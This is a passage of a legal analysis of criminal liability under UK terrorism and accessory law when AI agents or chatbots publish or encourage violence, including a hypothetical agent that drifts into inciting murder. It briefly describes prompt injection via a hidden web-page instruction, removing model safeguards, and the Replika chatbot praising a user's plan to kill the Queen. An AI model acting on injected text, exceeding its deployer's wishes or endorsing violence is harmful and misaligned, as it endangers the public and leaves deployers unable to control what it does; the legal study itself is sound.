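The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy made the best-known attempt to fit AI into these categories. Kingston's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) summarises his three models. In "perpetration via another", the AI system is treated like a child or an animal, and the programmer or user is the perpetrator. The "natural probable consequence" model covers offences that nobody planned. Programmers or users may be liable if they knew the offence was a natural and probable consequence of their program or how they used it. Under "direct liability", the AI system is itself the offender, at least for strict liability offences such as speeding.

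Direct liability is of no use while courts cannot try software, and Kingston notes that it is unclear who or what a court would punish. Perpetration via another adds little, though it looks more practical. A prosecutor who can call the software a tool does not need this model, and otherwise must still explain how software can be "another". The model also allows for two possible perpetrators without specifying which is responsible. The perpetrator has to be whichever of them had the necessary state of mind, which the prosecution must prove in the usual way. Hallevy accepted that the model does not suit a system that commits an offence its software was not designed to commit. This excludes most of the hard cases, including the two versions of the war page in which the deployer did not want the posts.

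### When the agent does something its user did not want

Lanham argues that a go-between who does something the instigator does not want is not the instigator's agent or instrument. Whether this puts an AI agent that moves from maps to calls for murder outside the doctrine depends on what went differently from the plan. In *Michael*, the plan failed at the first step and the wrong person gave the poison, but the baby died as the mother had wished. Krook retells an older case, *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The man was guilty of murder although he had meant to kill his wife. A defendant who intended that kind of harm is still guilty if it happens by a different route or to a different victim.

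A deployer who wanted followers to attack soldiers is therefore not helped by the agent urging them to attack civilians instead, since both messages encourage terrorism and the offence does not depend on particular wording. A deployer who wanted only crude insults has a much stronger argument against liability if the agent incites murder, because incitement to murder is different in kind from an insult. Similarly, Krook thinks that a user who asks an agent for one crime and gets an unrelated one, neither intended nor foreseen, is not liable for the second. The case is harder when a deployer wanted anger but half expected incitement and got it. That deployer's aims do not clearly settle liability, which depends on their awareness of the risk.

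The go-between's own purpose also matters. Pinkstone sent methylamphetamine by air cargo from Sydney to Perth, where a police officer in an airline uniform handed it to the man who came to collect it. The airline was Pinkstone's innocent instrument, but according to the High Court of Australia the officer was not, because the police were acting independently, even though Pinkstone had intended the handover. Pinkstone was still guilty, since the statute defined supplying a drug to include sending it.

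A stranger could hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent is likely to read, to make it publish a call to murder. The agent would then be the stranger's instrument, and a deployer who knew nothing about it would be like someone whose computer has a virus. Kingston mentions a British teenager charged with a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a computer with traffic. The teenager's lawyer persuaded the jury that a hidden program might have launched the attack and then erased itself. A deployer running this defence would want a full record of what the agent had read.

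When the go-between does something unwanted, Lanham suggests asking whether the instigator caused the harm, rather than whether the go-between was an instrument. In *Wilson v State* (1934), bank robbers in Arkansas forced a teller to go with them as a human shield, and the town marshal accidentally killed the teller while shooting at the robbers. The marshal was nobody's instrument and was trying to stop the robbery, but the state's Supreme Court still held a robber guilty of murder. On Lanham's view, an instigator becomes a principal once their contribution is dominant enough. A deployer who supplies the account, the goal and the tools contributes a great deal to every post, so this reasoning could make even an unwanted message the deployer's act. The prosecution would still have to prove fault.

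### Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain

In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the defendant prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction, holding that a supplier does not cause a drug to enter the body of a fully informed and responsible adult who freely chooses to take it. The judges explained that the criminal law generally assumes people have free will, with exceptions for children, people who are vulnerable or not fully responsible for their actions, and anyone acting under duress, deception or mistake.

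The deployer might argue that the AI agent made its own choice, like the drug user in *Kennedy* who injected himself. But the rule in *Kennedy* protects the autonomy of human adults, and English law does not recognise software as having autonomy. Even a person breaks the chain of causation only by acting freely and knowing what they are doing, so a deceived nurse or a small boy would not break it.

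The defence would do better to argue that the message was a freak event that broke the chain of causation. In *Empress Car Company v National Rivers Authority* (1998), someone opened an unlocked tap on a company's diesel tank, and the diesel ran into a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing pollution because such tampering is an ordinary fact of life. The judges in *Kennedy* confined that reasoning to its own context, so an informed adult's free choice can still break the chain. An AI agent makes no such choice, so a court could reasonably ask whether its output was ordinary or extraordinary. The answer would depend on evidence about how agents behave when their goal is to attract attention.

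*Kennedy* is more useful to developers. If a deployer tells a model to write a call to murder, reads it and posts it, the deployer has made a free and informed choice. The developer is then in much the same position as Kennedy, who handed over the syringe.

A user may also try to stop what they have started. In the Australian case *White v Ridley* (1978), a man sent drugs to Australia by air and then tried unsuccessfully to stop the airline from carrying them, according to Student Law Notes' *White v Ridley (1978) 140 CLR 342*. The High Court upheld his conviction. One of the judges, Harry Gibbs, thought a change of heart helps only if the person calls off the crime in time and takes whatever reasonable steps are available to undo what they set going. The Attorney-General's Department cites the case for the rule that an importer's offence is complete once the unwitting carrier enters Australia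 with the drug.

White needed the airline's cooperation, whereas a deployer can switch off an agent in minutes. If the deployer who wanted incitement lost their nerve on day five, shutting the agent down would stop the message from appearing. Typing "be careful" and leaving it running would be a weaker attempt to withdraw than White's, and a court would be unlikely to accept it.

### The three deployers

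A deployer who wanted the posts is guilty of encouraging terrorism, whichever label a court uses. Launching the agent is like leaving poison in someone's food. The defendant has the intention when he acts, so it does not matter that the message appears five days after the launch. The bland instruction makes the intention harder to prove, but it is no defence once the prosecution has proved that intention.

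Whether the AI counts as an innocent agent or a tool matters when the deployer suspected that such posts might appear. The English definition of innocent agency requires the defendant to cause the external elements of the offence intentionally, and someone who runs a risk of incitement has not intentionally caused it. The prosecution could reply that the deployer intentionally caused the agent to post and was reckless about what the posts would say. Australia's code supports this split, because it requires only the fault element that applies to each part of the offence, but it also requires "another person", which excludes software. Treating the agent as a tool avoids both difficulties. The deployer meant to publish whatever the agent wrote, and the only question left is whether the deployer was reckless about the effect.

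A deployer who never thought of the danger does not commit the section 1 offence by launching the agent, because they lack the required fault whether the agent is classed as a tool or an innocent agent. The classification could matter if the agent posted a picture of a banned group's flag, because the offence of publishing such an image requires little or no fault. If the agent is a tool, the deployer has published the image and is at real risk of conviction. Under the definition of innocent agency, the deployer could reply that they never intentionally caused anyone to publish a flag.

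That deployer might also be somebody else's instrument. Suppose a supporter of the banned group had fine-tuned a model on the group's propaganda and given it away as a marketing assistant, hoping that people would connect it to their accounts. The supporter would then be the principal, because the deployer is a person who unknowingly publishes the material, much like the nurse if she had given the baby the "medicine".

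## Complicity and the offences of assisting crime

On the war page, the message on day six would not have appeared without the company that trained the model and the one that built the agent software. Under English law, a person who helps with a crime can be guilty of it as an accessory, but only if somebody carries it out. Since 2008, a person can also commit an offence by doing something that could encourage or assist a crime, with the necessary intention or belief, even if the crime never happens.

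### Why an accessory needs a principal

Under the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, the courts can try and punish as a principal anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an indictable offence (one that a jury can try). Aiding, abetting and counselling mean helping or encouraging. Procuring means bringing the crime about, and the person who carries it out may not know what is going on. In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 1 of 1975)*, the Court of Appeal held that someone who secretly adds alcohol to a driver's drink can procure the offence of driving over the limit.

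An accessory's guilt depends on what the principal did. *Secondary Parties Crime*, a guide by the barristers' chambers 6KBW, defines the principal as the "person or persons" who commit the conduct element. *R v Kenning* (2008) concerned a shop that sold equipment for growing cannabis. The Court of Appeal held that nobody can be guilty of aiding or procuring an offence unless its conduct element took place. According to the New Law Journal's *Criminal law* (2008), the court also held that attempting to aid a crime is not an offence and that agreeing to aid one is not a conspiracy.

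However, the principal does not have to be guilty. In *R v Millward* (1994), an employer told an employee to take a tractor and trailer with a poor hitch onto a public road. The trailer came loose, hit a car and killed a passenger. LawTeacher's *R v Millward* (2018) recounts that the employee was not guilty of causing death by reckless driving, but the employer was guilty of procuring it. The Court of Appeal upheld the employer's conviction. According to PastPaperHero's *R v Millward*, the prosecution had to show that the employer meant to bring about the driving and knew that the vehicle was unsafe.

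In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus driver reversed on his conductor's signals and hit two pedestrians. The driver had reasonably relied on the signals, so he had not driven carelessly, and the conductor could not be an accessory to careless driving that had not happened. Lanham lists the case as a possible example of a perpetrator who did not even commit the conduct element. A principal's acquittal can also defeat an accessory charge for a more serious offence. In *R v Nicholls* (1997), the Crown failed to uphold a conviction for aiding a murder after the alleged principal was acquitted, according to *R v Anthony Nicholls*, a note from the LCCSA, an association of London solicitors.

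An AI agent is not a person, so it cannot be a principal even in the limited sense in which Millward's employee was one. A helper's liability therefore depends on whether some human or company did what the offence forbids. If a court accepts that the deployer published the message, anyone who deliberately helped the deployer can be an accessory, and a deployer who suspected nothing is in the same position as Millward's employee. If a court decides that the deployer did not publish it, the case looks more like the bus case. To convict someone upstream, a prosecutor would still need to prove that either the deployer or that person published the message.

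The supporter of a banned group who disguises a propaganda model as a marketing assistant could be guilty as an accessory who procured the deployer's publication, much like the person who laced the driver's drink, instead of as a principal who used an innocent agent. English judges have not always separated the two ideas. In the judgment in *Regina v Cogan and Another*, the husband was "using him as a means to procure a criminal purpose". For an offence of publishing, the choice makes little practical difference, because the maximum sentence is the same.

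### What an accessory must intend

For about thirty years, English courts convicted some accessories who had not intended to help with the crime in question. The rule came from *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen*, a 1984 appeal from Hong Kong. If two people set out to commit one crime and one of them went on to commit a second, the other person was also guilty of the second crime if they had foreseen it as a possibility.

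In *R v Jogee*, Hughes and Toulson (2016) held for the UK Supreme Court that the law had been wrong to treat foresight of a crime as enough to convict an accessory. Jogee had spent the evening drinking and taking drugs with a friend, Hirsi, who then stabbed a man to death with a kitchen knife in the hallway of a house in Leicester. Jogee was at the front of the house, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part and realised that Hirsi might stab the man, intending to cause him really serious harm. The Supreme Court said that foresight is evidence of intention, and sometimes strong evidence, but a jury must still decide whether the accessory intended to assist or encourage the crime.

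The accessory must also know the facts that make the principal's conduct criminal. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), a builder sold a house for £250 more than the law allowed. Two partners in the firm of solicitors that handled the sale did not know about the extra payment, so the court held that they were not guilty of aiding the offence, although their work had helped the sale go through. A company that hosts an AI agent without knowing what it posts is in a similar position.

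A person can intend to assist a crime without wanting it to happen. Hughes and Toulson give the example of someone who supplies a weapon to a buyer with no lawful use for it, meaning to give him the means to commit a crime but not caring whether he uses it. That supplier can be an accessory, as can a seller who only wants to complete the sale. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The Coal Board was guilty of aiding the offence, although it had nothing to gain from the lorry being overloaded.

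An accessory need not know exactly which crime will follow. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), Maxwell, a member of the loyalist paramilitary group the Ulster Volunteer Force, drove ahead of a car to guide it to an inn. He knew the men in the car intended a violent attack, but not whether they would use guns, a bomb or fire. They used a bomb, and Maxwell was guilty because the crime was within the range of offences he had intentionally helped with.

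*Maxwell* would cover a programmer who builds a posting agent for people he knows to be propagandists for a banned group. He may not know whether the next post will urge attacks, invite support for the group or share a bomb-making manual, but he intends to help with whichever it is. The case gives much weaker support for convicting the developer of a general model, who knows only that some customer may do something illegal, whereas Maxwell knew that particular men were on their way to attack a particular building.

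Krook (2026) still relies on *Chan Wing-siu*, whose rule the Supreme Court has abandoned. Krook argues that a user who asks an AI agent for one crime and gets a larger one of the same kind is responsible if they foresaw it as a "possible" outcome of the joint enterprise. The analogy was doubtful even under the old rule, because a joint enterprise needs at least two people. The user should be judged as a principal who used a tool. Relying on the old rule may not change the result for the offence of encouraging terrorism, because a deployer who foresaw calls to violence and unreasonably took the risk was reckless. But it matters a great deal for a crime such as murder, which requires intention.

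Help can also be too remote to count. The prosecution does not have to show that an accessory's help made any difference, but the help must not have faded into the background by the time of the crime. Hughes and Toulson, who call this a question of fact and degree, cite a 1672 case in which three men rode out to rob travellers. One of them took another road, and he was not an accessory to the robbery the others committed later that day. Dyson (2022), a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that English law should make clear how much an accessory must contribute. A clearer rule would be useful for AI, where a developer may have finished work on a model months before somebody misuses it.

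### Encouraging or assisting a crime that may never happen

Part 2 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* replaced the common law offence of incitement with three new offences. Each requires an act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, but the crime need not happen. Under section 44, the defendant must intend to encourage or assist the crime. Under section 45, it is enough to believe that the crime will be committed and that the act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers a person who believes that one or more of several crimes will be committed but does not know which, such as someone who lends a man a van, expecting him to use it for either robbery or arson. The maximum penalty is usually that for the crime the defendant had in mind, but if that crime is murder, the sentence can be life.

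These offences close some of the gap that *Kenning* left. They also make part of Krook's analysis out of date. Krook writes that if a user gets help from a developer or a hired worker but then decides not to rob the bank, those who helped are immune from prosecution. That was broadly true of assistance before these offences came into force in October 2008. Now a worker who teaches the user to pick locks, intending to help with the robbery, is guilty even if the user never attempts it.

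Hall applies the same reasoning to AI. A person who gives someone a chatbot, intending to help them produce bomb-making instructions, commits an offence even if the chatbot never produces any. But Hall describes the Act as complicated, unwieldy and rarely used. In one of the few recent cases, a jury convicted Gavin Plumb in 2024 of trying to recruit others to kidnap, rape and murder a celebrity.

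The *Serious Crime Act 2007* treats the terrorism offences inconsistently. Schedule 3 lists offences that the courts must disregard under sections 45 and 46, including encouraging terrorism and disseminating terrorist publications (sections 1 and 2 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*). According to the official notes to the 2007 Act, the listed offences are generally statutory forms of incitement. Someone who helps an encourager is two steps away from any violence, and Parliament did not want belief alone to be enough for liability at that distance.

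The list of exclusions omits the offences of supporting a proscribed organisation and possessing information useful to a terrorist. A supplier who believes that a customer will use a model to praise a banned group may therefore be guilty, but one who believes that the customer will use it to urge the murder of civilians is guilty only if they intend to help. Hall calls this difference arguably anomalous and suggests that Parliament could reconsider the exclusion.

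#### What the helper must expect

Hall thinks that even section 44 would be hard to use against someone who builds a propaganda tool, because the prosecution would have to prove that the builder intended to help produce the small part of terrorist propaganda that breaks the law. Section 47 may make this easier, because the builder must intend to help with the act but need only be reckless about the circumstances or consequences that make it criminal. A prosecutor could argue that the builder intended to help people publish propaganda and was reckless about whether readers would take it as a call to terrorism. The defence would reply that the call to terrorism is central to the offence, not just a circumstance of it, and there is little case law to settle the point.

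Section 47 also covers cases where the person helped lacks fault. The prosecution can show that the helper believed the other person would act with the necessary fault, was reckless about whether they would, or would have had that fault if they had done the act themselves. The last option catches the supporter with the fake marketing assistant, because the supporter wants to encourage terrorism even though the deployer does not.

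This rule does not solve the problem of a machine that has no state of mind. It makes up only for missing fault, so there must still be an act that would amount to an offence, and an output that no person publishes is not such an act.

#### Help at one remove

Under section 66, if one person arranges for another to do something that could assist a crime, and the other does it, the law treats the first person as having done it too. Hall takes this to be the only way to hold people liable for indirect help. Someone who trains a model that a third party later puts online has not arranged for the third party to do anything, so Hall thinks that person is not liable. This limit is likely to protect a developer less if it offers the model directly to the public through its own website, as many do, because there is then nobody between it and the customer.

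#### Acting reasonably

Section 50 gives a defence to defendants who prove that they acted reasonably in the circumstances they knew about or reasonably believed to exist. The court must consider how serious the expected crime was and what purpose or authority the defendant claims to have had. A researcher who builds an extremist chatbot to test a moderation system has an obvious argument that this was reasonable. Hall expects a court to find it very hard to decide whether it was reasonable to release a general model that has many benefits but that a few people will use for terrorism.

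### The argument from virtual certainty

Suppose one user in a million will use a model to write and publish terrorist content. If ten million people use it, the chance that none of them does is about one in 22,000, so the developer can be virtually certain that somebody will. A man who blows up a plane to claim the insurance on its cargo may hope the pilot survives, but a jury can still find that he intended to kill the pilot, because he knew the death was virtually certain.

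Hall compared makers of general models with makers of word processors to explain why a new offence of creating a terrorist chatbot should not depend on intention alone. But the argument also puts developers at risk under existing law, since section 44 applies to anyone who intends to assist a crime.

One reply is in section 44(2) of the Act, under which people do not intend to encourage or assist a crime "merely because" that was a foreseeable consequence of what they did. A speaker in the Commons debate on the bill observed that this gives intention a particular meaning (TheyWorkForYou, 2007). The official notes go further and state that foresight of consequences is not enough. A prosecutor could still argue that the subsection covers only consequences that people could have foreseen, and leaves a jury free to infer intention from what the defendant was actually certain would happen. But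 *Jogee* favours the developer, because the judges treated section 44(2) as an example of Parliament separating foresight from intention.

The developer's certainty also differs from the bomber's. The bomber knows that his bomb will kill the people on that plane, while the developer knows that someone among a large number of customers will commit a terrorist crime, though any particular customer is extremely unlikely to. Car manufacturers are certain that some buyers will kill people by driving dangerously, but nobody thinks they intend those deaths. A definition of intention that covered them, along with the makers of kitchen knives and word processors, would be useless for deciding who deserves punishment.

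Unlike a word processor, a model composes the message, and an AI agent may do so without anyone having asked for it. A model's developer can also train it to refuse some requests, which the maker of a word processor cannot realistically do. These differences do not turn foresight into intention, but they could matter a great deal when a court decides what was reasonable.

That question is most likely to arise under section 45, which does not require intention. A developer who believes that customers will use its model to invite support for banned groups has the state of mind that the section describes. The dispute would then be about which act the prosecution relies on. A developer that sells the model to one customer does not believe that this customer will commit a crime, but it may well believe that somebody will if the act is the release of the model to the public, and under the Act an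 "act" includes a course of conduct.

Hall thinks that such belief would be hard to prove unless somebody had specially adapted the model for terrorism. But a developer that monitors its users may know quite a lot about how they use its model. Krook recounts how the AI company Anthropic identified hackers who had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. A company that finds its users producing terrorist propaganda can hardly claim to be unaware of it.

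On the wording of the Act, a general developer's main protection may therefore be the defence of acting reasonably, which the developer has to prove. The developer's safeguards, its response to known misuse and the model's value to everyone else would all be relevant. Hall would prefer to exclude general models altogether, because he thinks creating them is too remote from terrorism to justify criminal liability, even if the developer paid too little attention to safeguards.

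### When the machine encourages the human

In October 2023, a court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years in prison for treason. He had gone into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail, who was mentally ill, had held long conversations with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he wrote that he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". It also reassured him that he would succeed. According to Krook, who wrongly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace, the judge found that these replies were part of the reason for what Chail did.

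A friend who had sent Chail the same messages as Sarai might well have been guilty as an accessory, because very little encouragement is necessary. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the Court of Appeal considered a husband who hears that another man is going to kill his wife and answers "oh goody". Those words would be enough if he meant them as encouragement. Chail was guilty, but he had no accessory because Sarai was not a person and could not intend anything.

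The company behind the app was not an obvious alternative defendant. To be an accessory, somebody there would have had to know what Chail was planning and intend to encourage it. The offences in the 2007 Act would have required intention or belief. Designing a companion that agrees with whatever its user says may be careless, but carelessness is not enough for any of these offences.

The answer should be different if a designer wants users to kill. Hall reasons that a private conversation with a chatbot involves no terrorism offence, and concludes that someone who builds a chatbot to radicalise lonely people does nothing capable of encouraging or assisting one. This is persuasive if the designer only wants users to hold violent opinions, but much less so if the designer wants them to carry out attacks, because murder is an offence wherever the encouragement takes place. The official notes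 to the Act give the example of a man in Belgium who emails someone in London, urging him to plant a bomb on the Underground. A designer who uses a chatbot to deliver the same message does not know its exact wording or who will receive it, but has the same aim. Hall accepts that section 44 covers a person who creates a model intending it to help others commit acts of terrorism.

The war page raises the same issue if a follower reads the message on day six and attacks somebody. A deployer who wanted such attacks has encouraged this one through the AI agent and could be an accessory to murder. The prosecution would have to show that the message reached the attacker, but the deployer could be liable even if the attack would have happened anyway. A deployer who only suspected that the agent might publish such a message did not intend to encourage murder and is not an accessory to it.

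### The people upstream of the war page

The developer of the general model faces the least risk of liability. It supplied the same service to everyone and had never heard of the deployer, so it did not intend to help publish the message, whether the deployer wanted the message, suspected that it might appear or never thought about it. The belief offence in section 45 does not apply to encouraging terrorism. It would be available in principle if the message also praised a banned group, but the developer would have to expect customers to commit the offence of expressing support for the group, or at least be reckless about whether they had the necessary fault. Since *R v ABJ*, that offence has required speakers to know what their words support, and people who let an agent post messages they have not read often do not know this.

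Developers may be most likely to face liability over the least serious of the terrorism offences, publishing an image of a banned group's flag, because it requires so little fault from the publisher. A developer that believed its customers would publish such images through their agents could be guilty of assisting them, subject to the defence of acting reasonably.

The company that built the agent software is closer to the deployer, particularly if it advertises the software as a way to win followers without effort, but it does not intend every post that follows. If the reader who warns the deployer on day seven also copies in the company, the company then knows about one particular customer. If it keeps running the agent for that customer, it starts to resemble the weighbridge operator who let the overloaded lorry leave, although the operator knew that the lorry was overloaded, while the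 company can only guess what the agent will post next.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards and puts the altered model online is harder to classify. Hall considers this too remote from terrorism unless the person did it specifically to make terrorist content possible. Many people want unrestricted models for lawful reasons, such as writing violent fiction. But a person who believes that supporters of a banned group will use the model to promote the group could fall within section 45, and would have a weaker argument that they acted reasonably than a developer who had tried to prevent misuse.

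A supporter of a banned group who trains a model on its propaganda and offers it for download as a marketing assistant is guilty of the section 44 offence if the prosecution can prove that the purpose was to encourage or assist a crime, even if nobody ever connects the model to an account. If an unsuspecting deployer does connect it and the model posts the group's message, the supporter is also guilty of encouraging terrorism. The case is weaker against someone who only collected the training propaganda and had no say in the model's release. If the supporter and the collector had agreed to publish calls to violence, the prosecution could charge them both with conspiracy.

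Many of these people will be outside the UK. Under section 52, they can still be liable if they knew or believed that the crime they had in mind might take place at least partly in England or Wales. Prosecutors can charge online service providers established in the European Economic Area only where this is necessary and proportionate on grounds of public policy. Any consent needed to prosecute the main offence is also needed to prosecute the offence of assisting it, so a charge of assisting the encouragement of terrorism would need the approval of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

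## Recklessness, and failing to stop an agent

The people upstream of the war page are hard to convict because most of the assistance offences depend on what they intended or believed. The deployer has less protection because recklessness is enough for encouraging terrorism and for disseminating terrorist publications. A deployer who never wanted the message on day six could therefore be guilty of publishing it. The *Terrorism Act 2006* does not define recklessness, so its meaning comes from case law.

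### The test in R v G

One night in August 2000, two boys aged 11 and 12 went into the yard behind a shop, set fire to some newspapers and left them burning under a plastic bin. The fire spread to the shop and did about £1 million of damage. The boys had expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, but a jury convicted them of arson, because English law then counted people as reckless if they gave no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to an ordinary adult.

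The House of Lords quashed the convictions in *R v G* (2003). According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the ruling means that the prosecution must prove the defendant was aware of the risk, and that the defendant's age and personal characteristics are relevant. A person is now reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will happen and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances they know about.

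The second half of the test asks whether taking the risk was reasonable, which is why a surgeon who knows that a patient may die is not reckless. On the war page, the only benefit of taking the risk is a bigger audience, and the deployer could easily reduce the risk by having the agent ask before posting. A deployer who knew that the agent might incite violence would struggle to show that launching it without any check was reasonable.

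The judges thought that a conviction for a serious crime should require a culpable state of mind, and that failing to notice a danger is not one. Negligence is therefore not enough for the offences in the 2006 Act. Krook would change this by making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. For an offence with a 15-year maximum, that would be harsher than the rule the House of Lords abolished, because even a deployer who had thought about the danger and taken sensible precautions could be convicted.

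Juries do not have to believe a defendant who claims not to have seen the risk. *The unresolved problem of recklessness* points out that they may infer the defendant was aware of a risk everybody would have known about. In *R v Parker* (1977), a man lost his temper and smashed down the receiver of a public telephone, breaking it. He said it had not occurred to him that it might break, but the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction because he obviously knew that telephones are breakable. The High Court of Australia has noted that Lord Bingham, in *R v G*, rejected the idea that the new test would acquit people who ought to be convicted.

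### What the risk has to be

Under section 1 of the 2006 Act, the deployer must be reckless about whether members of the public will be encouraged "by the statement" to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism, or certain listed offences such as hijacking. A deployer is not reckless in this sense if they only suspect that the agent might cause trouble, worry that it will spread rumours or get the account suspended, or expect readers to end up hating one side in the war.

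Section 2, on terrorist publications, instead requires the deployer to be reckless about whether "his conduct" has the effect of encouraging or assisting terrorism. This wording suits cases involving agents slightly better, because the prosecution can point to the decision to let software reshare whatever is popular, without having to link the deployer's state of mind to a particular video.

Recklessness under section 12(1A) of the *Terrorism Act 2000* concerns the risk that the people addressed will be encouraged to support a proscribed organisation. Awareness of that risk is not enough for guilt, because the defendant must also have the knowledge that *R v ABJ* requires.

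The law is less clear on how likely the result must seem. In a 2023 report on protests, from which the UK Supreme Court quoted in *R v ABJ*, Hall argued that because section 12(1A) refers to whether someone "will" be encouraged, the speaker must be aware of a "sufficient likelihood" of it. Ministers had told Parliament at one point that the speaker must know the words "may" generate support and at another that they "would". Section 1 also uses "will", so a deployer could make the same argument. But the ordinary test for recklessness has no minimum probability, because even a small risk can be unreasonable to take if the possible harm is serious and there is little to gain.

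Deployers are also in an unusual position because they must guess both what the agent will write and how readers will react, whereas a human propagandist already knows the words and must guess only the reaction.

### Foreseeing the kind of post but not the words

Hall considers a chatbot that comments on other people's posts on a platform such as X or Telegram and produces terrorist propaganda. Hall thinks the prosecution cannot show that the person prompting the bot published a statement whose likely consequences they understood unless it can prove that they could predict the bot's output. Without that proof, the person would lack the fault required by sections 1 and 2. Hall also sees "formidable" difficulties in proving the offences of supporting a proscribed organisation, since the defendant would not have known precisely what the chatbot would say.

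The wording of section 1 gives this argument some support, because recklessness about the effect of "the statement" seems to assume that the defendant has a particular statement in mind. The official notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006* also describe one of its rules as ensuring that a person is "only liable for statements that he knows about".

The reply is that recklessness is about risk, and people can be aware of a risk without knowing the details. Suppose a radio producer hears, on the night after a riot, that several callers plan to urge listeners to burn down a hostel, and puts the calls on air live anyway because they will be good for ratings. The producer does not know the callers' exact words but knows what kind of thing to expect, and it would be strange if that ignorance were a defence.

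Courts have accepted similar reasoning about violence. In *R v Savage* (1991), a woman threw a glass of beer over another woman, who was cut when the glass broke. The House of Lords held that a person can be guilty of maliciously wounding someone if they foresaw some physical harm, even if they did not foresee how serious it would be. The case shows that a defendant need not foresee events exactly as they happen. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a deployer who fails to foresee incitement has missed what makes the post criminal.

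One of Hall's examples suggests that predictability is a matter of degree. A person tells a chatbot that they love Hamas and asks for a picture of its flag to show their online friends. Hall thinks the offence of publishing such an image could apply if the person is responsible for the publication. That offence requires much less fault than section 1, but here too the user has not seen the picture, and the chatbot's output is unsurprising.

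Hall's argument is also about someone who prompts a chatbot, while the deployer controls the account on which an agent posts. Hall notes that the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which makes platforms deal with illegal content, already has a special rule for bots that depends on the inferred state of mind of the person "assumed to control the bot". The rule is for platforms and does not make anyone guilty of a crime, but it shows that the law can look for fault in someone who did not write the words.

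#### Whether the deployer must know what the post says

No court has decided whether a deployer must know the contents of an agent's post to be guilty under section 1. The Supreme Court required knowledge under section 12(1A), but that offence involves expressing an opinion, which is hard to do without knowing what the opinion is. Publishing is different because the 2006 Act defines it to include service providers, who often have not read what they make available.

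The rules on police notices also suggest that a person can be guilty without knowing about the statement. Someone who has complied with a notice can still lose the defence for other people's views over a repeat they do not know about, if their precautions were inadequate. That rule would have little purpose if ignorance of a statement always led to acquittal. The official notes therefore seem to overstate the protection the Act gives.

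A deployer can probably be guilty under section 1 if they knew that the agent would publish posts and were aware of a real risk that some would encourage terrorism. Hall is right about a deployer with no reason to expect incitement, and probably right about section 12(1A). But if Hall means that a defendant must have been able to predict the words, that test is closer to knowledge than to recklessness.

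### Hoping for the best in Germany and Australia

Many deployers will say that they saw the risk but expected the model's safeguards to deal with it. In *Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset v Shimmen* (1986), a martial arts enthusiast showing off to friends aimed a kick at a shop window, confident that he would stop just short of the glass, and broke it. He was reckless because he knew there was still some risk and took it anyway. A deployer who tells an agent to avoid anything illegal and then leaves it alone may be in a similar position. The instruction helps the deployer if it makes the remaining risk reasonable to take, but a deployer who believes the risk is small is still aware of it.

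German law puts more weight on the defendant's attitude. Its lowest form of intention, *dolus eventualis* or conditional intent, requires a person to foresee a result as possible and accept it. A German court might therefore acquit a deployer who sincerely relied on the safeguards, even if an English court would find them reckless. But vague hope is not enough, and a deployer who did not care either way has accepted the result. German judges also tend to doubt claims of trust when the danger was very obvious.

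Australia's federal criminal code is closer to English law but requires the risk to be "substantial", according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*. If agents of this kind incite violence only once in many thousands of posts, an Australian defendant could argue that the risk was not substantial. An English court would consider that rate when deciding whether the risk was unreasonable. The actual rate would have to be established by evidence.

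### How the evidence changes over nine days

On day one, when the deployer launches the agent, the prosecution has to rely on evidence of the deployer's plans and experience. Evidence that the deployer had used similar agents before, or had joked to a friend that this one might "start a war of its own", would help to prove awareness. So would an instruction to get around the platform's moderation, since Hall says that using AI this way may be powerful evidence of intention or "willing recklessness". The bland instruction to enlarge the audience proves little on its own.

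The agent's posts become angrier between day one and day six, and a deployer who reads them can see the trend. Harsh but lawful posts do not prove that the deployer expected incitement, but they make it harder for the deployer to claim that they never considered the possibility. If the deployer has not looked at the page, the prosecution has only the evidence from day one.

When the agent publishes the first message on day six, the deployer who suspected it might do so is probably guilty of encouraging terrorism, but the deployer who never thought of it is not. From day seven, after reading the post that the reader sent, both know that the agent can produce incitement and has done so while following its current instruction. Neither can plausibly deny knowing the risk when it posts the second message on day nine.

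#### When the fault and the publishing must coincide

The remaining difficulty is that the deployer's last real act was on day one. A German case shows why the timing matters. In 2016, two men raced their cars through central Berlin, and one hit and killed another driver at a junction. The Federal Court of Justice overturned their murder convictions in 2018 because the trial court had found that they accepted the risk of killing someone only as they entered the junction, when it was too late to avoid the crash. The retrial court found that the driver who hit the victim had accepted the risk earlier, while he could still have braked, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld his murder conviction.

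The deployer is in a worse position than the racers at the junction, because a deployer who learns on day seven what the agent is doing can still prevent the second message.

The wording of section 1 also helps the prosecution, because it requires fault "at the time he publishes it or causes it to be published". If a person who schedules a post publishes it when it appears, the deployer published the second message on day nine, fully aware of the risk. The defence would say that the deployer did nothing that day. But using someone else's service can be publishing under the Act, and the deployer was arguably still using the social media account then, through the agent.

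English courts have treated other conduct as continuing until the defendant formed the state of mind required for the offence. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver accidentally stopped his car on a police officer's foot and then refused to move it. He was guilty of assault because leaving the car there continued the act he had begun by accident. The same reasoning would support treating the deployer as still publishing the first message on day seven. Even the deployer who had suspected nothing could then be guilty over that message, provided they had a fair chance to remove it.

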